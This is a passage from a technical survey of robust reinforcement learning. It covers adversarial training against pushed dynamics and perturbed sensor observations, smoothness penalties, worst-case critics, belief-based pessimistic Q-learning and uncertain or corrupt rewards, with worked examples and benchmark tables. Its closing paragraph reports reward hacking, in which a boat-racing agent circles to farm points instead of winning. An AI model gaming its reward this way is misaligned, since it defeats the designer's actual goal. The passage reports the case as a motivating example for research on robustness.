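Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary with enough force can always stop the agent from completing its task. Training can also fail for a reason unrelated to the adversary's strength.

Suppose the adversary in the small example can set $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1, and each player in turn learns the best reply to the other. Against $p=1$, the agent learns to play $a_1$. The adversary then sets $p=0$, the agent switches to $a_2$, and the adversary returns to $p=1$. This cycle repeats forever. Whenever training stops, the agent has a policy that earns nothing against the adversary's next reply. The agent never finds the coin toss, which would guarantee 2.37.

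Small steps do not always solve the problem. When both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 on the probability of reaching $G$, their distance from the solution grows by about 2 percent per step. The solution is $x=p=0.5$, where $x$ is the agent's probability of playing $a_1$. The extragradient method instead shrinks the distance by about 2 percent per step. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to take the real step from the original point.

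In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied RARL on linear-quadratic systems, the standard test case of control theory. In these systems, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. They found that greedy alternating updates can easily destabilize the system, making the state grow without limit. For example, if a controller halves a vehicle's distance from its lane at every step, but an adversary adds 0.6 times the current distance, the distance grows by 10 percent per step.

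Zhang, Hu and Başar proposed other algorithms, with stability guarantees for linear-quadratic systems. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that systems with linear dynamics everywhere are rare in practice. This limits the new guarantees more than it weakens the criticism of the earlier method, because a method that can fail on the simplest systems has no general guarantee on harder ones. Only experiments can show how often the earlier method fails on realistic robots.

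Experimental results for RARL are mixed. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), a RARL agent performed well under the original dynamics but in some settings became unstable under disturbances within the permitted limits, while controllers with a mathematical guarantee remained stable. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) compared RARL with robust Q-learning on a small grid problem in which a taxi carries passengers. Robust Q-learning earned more, and its results varied less during training. However, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) likens alternating training to fictitious play, a game theory method that often works well in practice despite having no general convergence guarantee.

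### Making adversarial training more stable

Many of the proposed remedies restrain the adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, argue that for systems that are hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The robot then keeps falling over, and most of the training data show falls instead of useful behaviour. Their method adds a condition from control theory to keep the system stable during training. Curriculum methods start with a weak adversary and gradually make it stronger. Other researchers change the update rule, for instance to the extragradient method, or change how the agent estimates values. *UACER* (2025) uses a group of critics to estimate values.

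Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, combine a restrained adversary with better value estimates. They give the adversary the reward

$$-\left(r+\rho(s)\right),$$

where $r$ is the agent's reward and $\rho(s)$ measures how close the robot is to failure, for example how far its torso has dropped below a safe height. The adversary loses reward when the robot is already in danger, so it attacks less there and more where the robot can still recover.

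The other change is to soft actor-critic, which uses two critics and takes the lower of their estimates. Wu and colleagues found that attacks make these estimates diverge. If one critic estimates 100 and the other 60, the algorithm uses 60, even if the true value is nearer 80. Wu and colleagues add a penalty on large differences between the estimates, scaled to the estimates' typical size.

Three adversaries were tested over five random starts on Walker-Run, in which a two-legged robot has to run. An adversary that attacked less when the robot was in danger led to higher returns and less variation between runs than one that ignored the danger. An adversary that attacked harder at those moments made training much less stable. The drawback in theory is that an adversary that holds back no longer searches for the worst case, so a policy that does well against it may still fail against one that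 keeps pushing a robot that has started to fall.

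## Uncertain observations of the state

A robot with perfect motors can still fall if a sensor misreports the angle of its knee. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that locates itself by GPS. If the reported position is slightly off, a route that looks safe may lead into a wall, even though the car and the road have not changed.

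They model such problems as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). This is an ordinary MDP with one addition: for every state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may show the agent. Each step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state $s$.
2. The adversary picks an observation $\hat s=\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
3. The agent sees only $\hat s$ and draws its action from the probabilities $\pi(\hat s,\cdot)$.
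4. The world moves on from the true state $s$, with its usual transition probabilities and rewards.

For a robot with numerical sensors, $B(s)$ usually contains every observation in which no reading is off by more than a perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

In an SA-MDP, the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions but not which state it is in, the reverse of a robust MDP. This makes planning harder because the agent can no longer choose an action for each state separately. Its choice on observing $\hat s$ applies in every state that the adversary can disguise as $\hat s$.

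### An example where the best policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. If it can trust its observations, it should move out of state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. It then receives 1 at every step, for a return of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

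Now suppose the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When it is in state 2 or 3, the adversary shows it state 1, so it moves and again earns nothing. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move earns 50, and the adversary can't lower this because the agent behaves the same way whatever it sees.

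| Policy | Return under attack from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for correct observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No memoryless policy is best from every starting state. To earn 100 when it starts in state 2 or 3, the agent must stay regardless of what it observes, but then it earns nothing when it starts in state 1. Robust MDPs without rectangularity have the same problem. A designer who knows how likely each starting state is can still look for the policy with the best average return, but that policy may have to randomize.

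Memory can remove the difficulty. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 only has to remember whether it has already moved. It can ignore its sensor, move once and then stay forever, which earns 100.

### The adversary's problem and the agent's problem

If the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary planning problem. The adversary's MDP has the same states, its actions are the observations it may show, and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. The agent's worst-case values satisfy

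$$v(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(\hat s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

The right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason that the robust Bellman operator is, so repeated updates converge to the solution. The worst-case adversary can be memoryless and deterministic.

An attacker that perturbs the agent's observations needs to plan ahead. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid in which the routes to a prize and to a trap share one cell, and both leave that cell to the right. An attacker that disrupts the agent's intended action at every step also disrupts this move, which keeps the agent away from the trap. A better attacker lets the agent move right and then misleads it toward the trap.

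If the adversary is fixed instead, the agent faces a POMDP in which the adversary determines the observation probabilities. Several states can then produce the same observation, and past observations and actions help the agent tell them apart. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary may report a cell next to the true one. The ordinary optimal policy reaches the target easily when observations are correct, but the worst adversary makes it run into a trap repeatedly. With this adversary held fixed, a POMDP solver found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned close to the maximum reward.

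That policy is a response to one adversary, and a different adversary might exploit a weakness in it. The full problem is to find a policy that does well against every adversary. This is harder than solving a POMDP, and POMDP solvers already work well only on fairly small problems.

The policies on this grid were tables, so the first one failed because of the behaviour it had learned, not because of a flaw in a neural network. Neural networks add a second weakness, which is sensitivity to small changes in the input. Some defences address one of these weaknesses, and some address both.

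### Making the policy smoother

One defence is to train the policy to act almost the same way on similar observations. To see why this limits the damage, let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities $\pi(s,\cdot)$ and $\pi(\hat s,\cdot)$, over all states $s$ and all observations $\hat s$ the adversary may show in $s$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest loss of return the adversary can cause from any starting state.

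At the first step, the attack changes the agent's action with probability at most $D$. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, a changed action costs at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. If the action stays the same, the loss from the next state onwards is at most $\Delta$, discounted by one step. Therefore

$$\Delta\le D\,\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\Delta\le\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

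Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a bound of this form, but their constant is slightly too small. It has $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ because one term in the proof is missing a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The bound is a weak guarantee. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=1$, it allows a loss of $20{,}000\,D$. Returns can't differ by more than 200, so the bound is uninformative once $D$ exceeds 0.01. It is mainly useful because it identifies $D$ as a quantity that training can reduce.

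SA-PPO does this for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. For continuous actions, the policy network outputs a mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the agent adds random noise with covariance $\Sigma$. SA-PPO adds this penalty to the training objective, multiplied by an adjustable weight:

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\left(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\right).$$

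Each term is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that the adversary can cause in one state, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that divergence. For a single motor with a noise level of 0.5, an attack that shifts the mean action by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most 0.1. The actual distance is 0.08.

To compute the penalty, the algorithm has to find the worst observation for each state. Ordinary gradient search can't start from the true observation, because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues tried adding noise to the search, which may miss the worst observation. They also tried convex relaxation, which computes, layer by layer, an upper limit on how far the network's output can move. Training then reduces an upper limit on the true penalty, and the limits on the output can also certify that an action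 won't change much under attack.

The table shows average natural return, followed by the return under the strongest of five attacks. The attack budget, measured on rescaled sensor readings, was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two robots.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 → 734 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| PPO, attacked in half of the training steps | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
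| PPO, attacked in every training step | 6 → 4 | −113 → −115 | 141 → 113 |
| SA-PPO with noisy search | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| SA-PPO with convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

SA-PPO lost far less of its return than PPO on Humanoid but still lost about two thirds of it on Hopper. Because results vary widely between training runs, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with at least 15 agents per method, and most SA-PPO agents were more robust than the PPO agents.

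Naive adversarial training, which attacks the agent while it learns, collapsed on all three robots (second and third rows). One likely reason is that the attack searched for observations that seemed to have a low value, and such observations need not lead the agent to a bad action. The attack used state values because PPO estimates the values of states but not of actions. When Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training again in 2021, the Hopper agent learned to hop, with a natural return of 2,755. Under attack, its return was only 291, less than half that of plain PPO.

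A similar penalty works for deep Q-networks (DQN), which use a neural network to estimate action values. It discourages any change in the top-ranked action. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

### Training with a learned adversary

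Smoothness doesn't help an agent that has learned a dangerous route. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the method in the 2021 paper, aims to change what the agent learns. Because the worst adversary is the solution of an MDP, a second network can learn it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training alternates between the agent and the adversary, as in RARL, but the adversary shifts the agent's observations instead of pushing the robot. Both are trained with PPO.

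The adversary outputs a shift for every sensor reading, and the algorithm clips the shifts to the budget. The adversary doesn't need access to the internals of the agent's network. Since the agent's problem is a POMDP, Zhang and colleagues also tried a policy with an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs.

The next table gives their results for the four-legged Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, at a budget of 0.15. For each method they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The last column is the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including newly trained adversaries.

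| Method | Natural return | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| Naive adversarial training | 3,469 | −672 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The learned adversary could make an ordinary PPO agent walk in the wrong direction, which is why some returns are negative. Memory gave little protection without adversarial training. Even ATLA with memory was much less robust than SA-PPO, probably because 111 readings give an adversary many ways to exploit a network that isn't smooth. Combining memory, adversarial training and SA-PPO's smoothness regularization did best and kept most of the natural return.

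On Hopper, which has only 11 sensor readings, ATLA with memory had a slightly higher return under attack than SA-PPO, 1,224 against 1,076. Adding the smoothness penalty raised ATLA's return to 1,772. Increasing the penalty in SA-PPO was not as effective as training with a learned adversary. At the largest weight tested, SA-PPO's natural return on Hopper fell to 1,436, and its return under attack was still below ATLA's.

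Like RARL, ATLA has to train two networks, and the training can be unstable.

### Worst-case values without an attacker

An attacker who controls only the observations can harm the agent only through the actions it then takes. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, use this fact to avoid training an attacker at all. Their method is called WocaR. For each state, it works out the set $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ of all actions that the current policy would take on some observation in $B(s)$. A critic then learns values that assume the worst of these actions at every future step:

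$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q_{\text{worst}}(s',a')\right].$$

This equation has the same form as the worst-case critic for perturbed actions in OA-TD3, except that the set of harmful actions depends on the policy. In the three-state example, the adversary can only make an agent stay if its policy is to always stay. If the policy stays on some observations and moves on others, the adversary can cause either action in any state, and the equation gives every state a value of zero.

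The critic can learn from stored experience, so WocaR needs no extra simulation. For neural networks, the method computes $A_{\text{adv}}$ by convex relaxation. The resulting set may include actions that no permitted attack could cause, so an exact solution of the equation would give a value at or below the true worst case. A trained critic only approximates that solution, but in tests by Liang and colleagues, its estimates rose and fell with the returns under the strongest attack.

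WocaR trains the policy to increase both its ordinary value and its worst-case value. It also adds a smoothness penalty, weighted in each state by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the agent's actions make little difference.

The worst-case critic can lead the agent to choose routes that smoothness alone would not. Liang and colleagues give the example of an agent that can walk home along two paths, one of which passes a bomb. One wrong step on that path is fatal however smooth the policy is, so the agent should take the other path.

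WocaR was tested on four Atari games, with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel. In BankHeist, the strongest attack reduced the return of SA-DQN, which adds the smoothness penalty to DQN, from 1,245 to 489, and that of WocaR from 1,220 to 754. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA.

On Walker2d, an agent trained against a learned attacker stronger than ATLA's learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping agent had adapted to its particular attacker.

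### Working out where the agent could be

These methods all treat the observation as the true state or rely on a network's memory to correct it. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), the agent instead keeps an explicit list of the states it might be in.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells and its sensor can be off by one cell. If the sensor reports cell 5, the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves one cell to the right, so it is now in 5, 6 or 7. If the sensor reports 5 again, only 5 and 6 remain possible. After another move to the right, the robot is in 6 or 7, and if the sensor then reports 8, it must be in 7.

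In a POMDP, such a belief would include a probability for each state. Here the agent doesn't know how the adversary picks its observations, so it keeps only a set of possible states, $M$, and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$a=\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M}Q(s,a).$$

If going forward is worth 10 in cell 6 but −20 in cell 7, and waiting is worth 4 in both, a robot that could be in either cell prefers to wait.

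Sun and Zheng use the same rule to compute the targets for Q-learning. The updates may never converge, because each change in the values alters the agent's policy, which alters the adversary's best reply and therefore the next target. Sun and Zheng still prove a bound on how far the resulting policy's return can fall below the best return without attacks, provided that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly between neighbouring states. But the bound grows with the number of states and the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is very loose in large problems.

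Real problems have too many states to list. For sensor readings, Sun and Zheng train a network with memory to sample likely true states. For game images, they use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise, to turn a perturbed image back into one the game could have produced.

Sun and Zheng tested the first version on a continuous grid with gold and a bomb. It earned 163 without attacks and 176 under an attack with a budget of 0.5, a difference well within the random variation over ten episodes. An ordinary DQN agent fell from 157 to −53 under the same attack. SA-DQN and WocaR also failed, scoring −100 and −63. Sun and Zheng suspect that these two methods failed because a shifted position on a grid is usually another valid position, which may call for a different action, and a smoothness penalty discourages the agent from telling the two apart. Both methods did worse than ordinary DQN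 even without an attack. Sun and Zheng attribute this to a mismatch between the true and perturbed states in training and testing, and to the approximate limits that both methods compute for the network's output.

Removing one part of the method at a time shows that different parts matter in different games. On the grid, the pessimistic rule alone earned −71 and the belief alone 46, so the agent needed both. In Pong, with changes of up to 15/255 per pixel, cleaning the image alone scored 18.8, and adding the pessimistic rule raised this only to 19.3. The protection in Pong works mostly because random-looking pixel noise produces images the game never shows. An attacker that used a diffusion model to make realistic false images would avoid this.

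### Is it the training or the decision rule?

Belief-based pessimistic Q-learning is pessimistic both when it learns values and when it chooses actions after training. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) separates the two. If the learned values provide the protection, a designer can train the agent pessimistically and then use the ordinary greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value and is faster to compute.

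They trained two kinds of agents under attack. Both chose actions with the pessimistic rule during training, but one learned from pessimistic targets and the other from ordinary ones. They then tested each set of learned values with both decision rules.

The first test was a 5×5 grid where the reward is −1 for each step, +10 for reaching the gold and −10 for hitting a bomb. An attacker can report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position, and runs last at most 1,000 steps. The table gives average returns over 500 independently trained agents. The third column gives returns against attackers trained on the same combination of values and rule. The last column uses each agent's lowest return across 21 attackers and the case with no attack.

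| Learning targets | Decision rule after training | Matched attackers | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks in training | greedy | −612 | −969 |
| Ordinary | greedy | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary | pessimistic | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | pessimistic | −435 | −744 |

By the measure in the last column, the pessimistic rule beat the greedy rule for 90 percent of agents with pessimistic values and 76 percent of those with ordinary values. Pessimistic targets helped less, improving results in 65 percent of the comparisons where both agents used the pessimistic rule. Training on attacked data with ordinary targets and a greedy rule was hardly better than standard Q-learning.

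Every combination did badly in absolute terms, since a return of −744 means the agent wandered for hundreds of steps. Even with no attacker, the fully pessimistic agent averaged −687. An error of one cell is large on such a small map, and the belief usually still contained three or four cells, some of them next to the bomb. This grid is therefore better evidence of which part of the method matters than of how well the method works.

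The rules differed much more clearly on a continuous version of the grid, where the errors were smaller. Against attackers that searched for the most harmful observation, the greedy rule scored about −16 and the pessimistic rule about 1. Pessimistic targets gave no measurable further benefit, though this comparison used only five agents per method.

The strongest evidence comes from CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues took agents trained without attacks and changed only their decision rule. With sensor errors of up to 0.05, the greedy rule averaged 291 steps under random noise and 300 under a search attack. The pessimistic rule reached 500 under both.

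So a designer may be able to add much of this protection to an agent after training, much as Herremans and colleagues did with planning for changed dynamics. With the extra search, each decision took 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long on CartPole, where it still took only about a millisecond.

The result depends on the belief containing the true state. In the continuous grid and CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues guaranteed this by computing the belief from the exact equations of motion, but a belief learned from data may leave the true state out. The protection also weakened in a smaller CartPole test that perturbed only the readings for the pole, where doubling the budget to 0.1 reduced the lowest average return under attack from 500 to 140. The study didn't include SA-DQN, WocaR or ATLA, so its findings apply only to belief-based pessimistic Q-learning.

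### Noise, drift and failing sensors

Most sensor errors are accidents, and random errors are often far less harmful than deliberate ones. In the 2020 experiments on Hopper, random noise within the budget lowered PPO's return from 3,168 to 2,915, while the strongest attack lowered it to 734. But the ordinary CartPole agents lost about 40 percent of their return to random errors alone.

If the designer knows how the noise behaves, the problem is an ordinary POMDP and can be modelled without an adversary. The agent can then reduce its error by combining readings. For a stationary car, averaging four independent satellite positions reduces a typical error of two metres to one metre. Averaging does not correct a sensor that always reports a position two metres too far north. Even if this offset is accidental, an adversary that shifts every observation the same way is a better model of it than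 random noise.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, study this kind of error by calculating how far the sensor's behaviour can drift from the model before a finished policy's performance drops too much. In one version, the error depends only on the state and the action, as with a badly calibrated instrument. In the other, it may depend on everything that has happened so far, but if the policy's memory has a finite number of internal states, it is enough to consider errors that depend on the current internal state.

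The usual set $B(s)$ applies the same limit to every reading, which fits natural errors poorly because readings differ in what they measure and in how strongly they affect the policy. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) proposes separate limits for each reading and state, chosen according to how much the return would fall.

An agent can fail even when its sensors are accurate. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that has seen heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. The car may learn to judge traffic partly by brightness and then fail on a busy night. A small budget around each reading doesn't cover this case, because a busy road looks very different from an empty one. A budget large enough to cover it would also admit many scenes that never occur. Ding and colleagues instead let the adversary change a hidden cause that affects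 several parts of the scene together, such as how many people are out at night. Their method outperformed the alternatives on eight driving and robot-arm tasks.

Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and check its actions at runtime. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) does this for small drones that must stay a safe distance apart when satellite navigation becomes unreliable. Such a filter can supplement robust training or replace it.

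## Uncertain rewards

An agent with the wrong reward function can do badly even if it sees its true state, controls its actions perfectly and knows every transition probability. This can happen in three ways. A planner may know only that the rewards lie in some set, like a farmer who must sow before knowing what each crop will sell for. A faulty sensor or a software bug may corrupt the rewards a learning agent receives. Or the rewards may come from a model trained on human judgements, and such a model is bound to be wrong in places.

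The farmer's problem is the closest to a robust MDP, and it is much easier to solve than the same problem with uncertain transitions.

### Why uncertain rewards are easier than uncertain transitions

Suppose the planner knows the transition probabilities but knows only that the reward function $r$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{R}$. The worst-case objective is then to maximize $\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}R(\pi,r)$, where $R(\pi,r)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under rewards $r$.

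This return depends on the policy only through how often the agent takes each action in each state. The state-action frequency

$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

counts these occasions and gives less weight to later ones. If $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a).$$

In the small example with $p=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that always plays $a_1$ has a total frequency of 5.26 at the start, 4.74 in $G$ and 0 in $B$. With a reward of 1 in $G$, its return is 4.74. If the reward in $G$ is actually 0.2, we can calculate the new return, $4.74\times0.2=0.95$, without solving the problem again.

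The return is therefore linear in the reward. A policy's return under the average of two reward functions is the average of its returns under each. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because they change the frequencies themselves. To find the worst rewards for a fixed memoryless policy, a planner solves a system of linear equations for $\mu$ and then minimizes the $\mu$-weighted sum of rewards over $\mathcal{R}$. This takes polynomial time if linear inequalities describe $\mathcal{R}$, whereas finding the worst transitions can be as hard as the Hamiltonian-cycle problem.

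Frequencies also show why the agent needs no memory. They must satisfy a balance condition in every state $s'$:

$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting there. In words, the discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The frequencies of every policy satisfy this condition, even if the policy uses its whole history. Conversely, any non-negative solution $\mu$ belongs to a memoryless policy, the one that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_b\mu(s,b)$. So every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart that earns the same return under every reward function. It follows, as Grand-Clément shows, that some memoryless policy is optimal for any compact set $\mathcal{R}$. The set does not have to be rectangular or even convex. Without rectangularity,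 though, the best policy may still depend on the starting state, as it can with uncertain transitions.

### A linear program for a list of candidate rewards

If $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite list $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the planner can find the best policy by linear programming. The unknowns are the frequencies and the guaranteed return $z$:

$$\max_{z,\,\mu\ge0}\;z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\bar r_i(s,a)\;\text{ for }i=1,\dots,K,$$

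together with the balance condition for each state. The solution gives the policy through the same formula as before.

Suppose the small example has two candidate reward functions. The rewards for $G$ and $B$ are 1 and 0 under the first, and 0.2 and 0.5 under the second. Always playing $a_1$ gives a return of 4.74 under the first candidate and 0.95 under the second. Always playing $a_2$ gives 0 under the first and 2.37 under the second. The returns of any other policy are a weighted average of these two pairs. The linear program finds the mixture with the highest minimum return, which plays $a_1$ with probability $5/13\approx0.38$ and returns 1.82 under both candidates.

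Because expected return is linear in the reward, the guarantee also covers every weighted average of the candidates. If the set is defined by linear inequalities rather than a list of candidates, the planner can still convert the problem into a linear program. Other convex constraints usually give a convex program.

### Whether the agent sees its rewards

In this theory, a policy can respond to past states and actions but not to past rewards. Grand-Clément shows that this matters with an example that has one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which.

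If the agent plays $a_1$ with probability $x$ and $\gamma=0.9$, its worst-case return is $10\min\{x,1-x\}$. The best guarantee is therefore 5, from tossing a coin at every step. An agent that sees its rewards needs only one coin toss. The first reward tells it which action pays, and it plays that action from then on. It earns

$$\frac12+\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}=9.5.$$

As with uncertain transitions, this advantage disappears if the set also contains every weighted average of the two reward functions. The adversary can then set the reward for both actions to 0.5, and the guarantee is 5 again.

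Grand-Clément proves that seeing rewards never improves the guarantee if the set is convex and compact. In that case it makes no difference who commits first, so there is one reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ under which no policy beats the memoryless guarantee, even if the agent knows that function from the start. (If the transitions are uncertain too, these simple arguments fail.)

### Policy penalties as protection against reward changes

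Many learning algorithms give the policy a bonus for staying random, usually to encourage exploration. This bonus also protects the policy against certain changes in the rewards.

The simplest case is an adversary that can change the rewards of the actions in each state, as long as the squared changes add up to at most $c^2$. The worst change lowers each action's reward in proportion to how often the policy takes that action, which reduces the expected reward by $c\lVert\pi(s,\cdot)\rVert_2$ per visit to the state. With two actions, a policy that always takes the same one loses $c$, while a policy that picks each with equal probability loses $0.71c$. Maximizing the worst-case return is therefore the same as maximizing the ordinary return minus this penalty.

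Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse the more common penalty $\alpha\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, whose average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ takes all actions equally often, this is an entropy bonus apart from a constant. They show that

$$\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_0(s_t,a_t)}\right)\right]=\max_\pi\min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}_\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r'(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

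The set $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ contains the reward functions $r'$ with

$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi_0(s,a)\,e^{(r(s,a)-r'(s,a))/\alpha}\le1,$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$. The worst of them is $r-\alpha\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. It lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than $\pi_0$ does, and raises the others.

In a one-state problem with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 and action $a_2$ gives 0. With an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha=1$, the best policy plays $a_1$ with probability 0.73. Its natural return is 7.31, and its return is at least 6.20 under every reward function in the set. Always playing $a_1$ has a natural return of 10 but a guaranteed return of only 3.07.

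Under the worst rewards for the mixed policy, both actions give a reward of 0.62. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that the best policy for a penalized objective is also an optimal policy for ordinary reinforcement learning under a worst-case reward. This property is weak in this example because every policy is optimal when both actions give the same reward.

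The set may also leave out ordinary errors. Suppose $a_1$ pays 0.5 and $a_2$ still pays nothing. The mixed policy then earns 3.66, well below 6.20. The theorem still holds, because the adversary can lower one reward only if it raises another. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) adds a budget $\epsilon$ that also lets the adversary lower all rewards together. A budget of 0.28 covers the error in the example and leaves the best policy unchanged, but reduces the guarantee to 3.39.

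Another limit is that, with several states, $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ depends on the policy through $d(s)$. Two policies then face different sets of possible rewards, so the penalized problem is not quite a robust MDP with a fixed set. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) points out the same dependence for several common penalties. One exception in the work of Ashlag and colleagues is a bonus for visiting all state-action pairs evenly, which corresponds to a fixed set.

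They also compare the usual bonus for random actions with a bonus for visiting many different states. The action bonus protects against an adversary that lowers the reward of the action the agent chooses most often in each state, while the state bonus protects against one that lowers rewards in the states the agent visits most. In a robot-arm task, they trained agents without obstacles and then blocked the best path. The agent with the state bonus often went around the obstacle, while the agent with the action bonus mostly tried small variations on the blocked path. However, the state bonus needs more simulated runs to work well, because the agent has to estimate which states its policy visits.

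None of these bonuses can replace an uncertainty set over transitions. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no non-zero penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions equals the loss from changed transitions for every reward function. If all rewards are zero, changed transitions cause no loss, so the penalty must be zero. Because the penalty does not depend on the rewards, it must then be zero for every reward function. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues used for changed transitions avoid this problem because they depend on the value function, which changes with the rewards. Ashlag and colleagues also show that an entropy bonus can make an agent's bad outcomes arbitrarily worse, which matters if the designer cares about more than the average return.

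### When the reward signal is corrupt

So far, the planner has known which rewards are possible. A learning agent has to find out what is rewarding from a signal that may be wrong. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over. It lost every race but scored about 20 percent more than a winning strategy would have.

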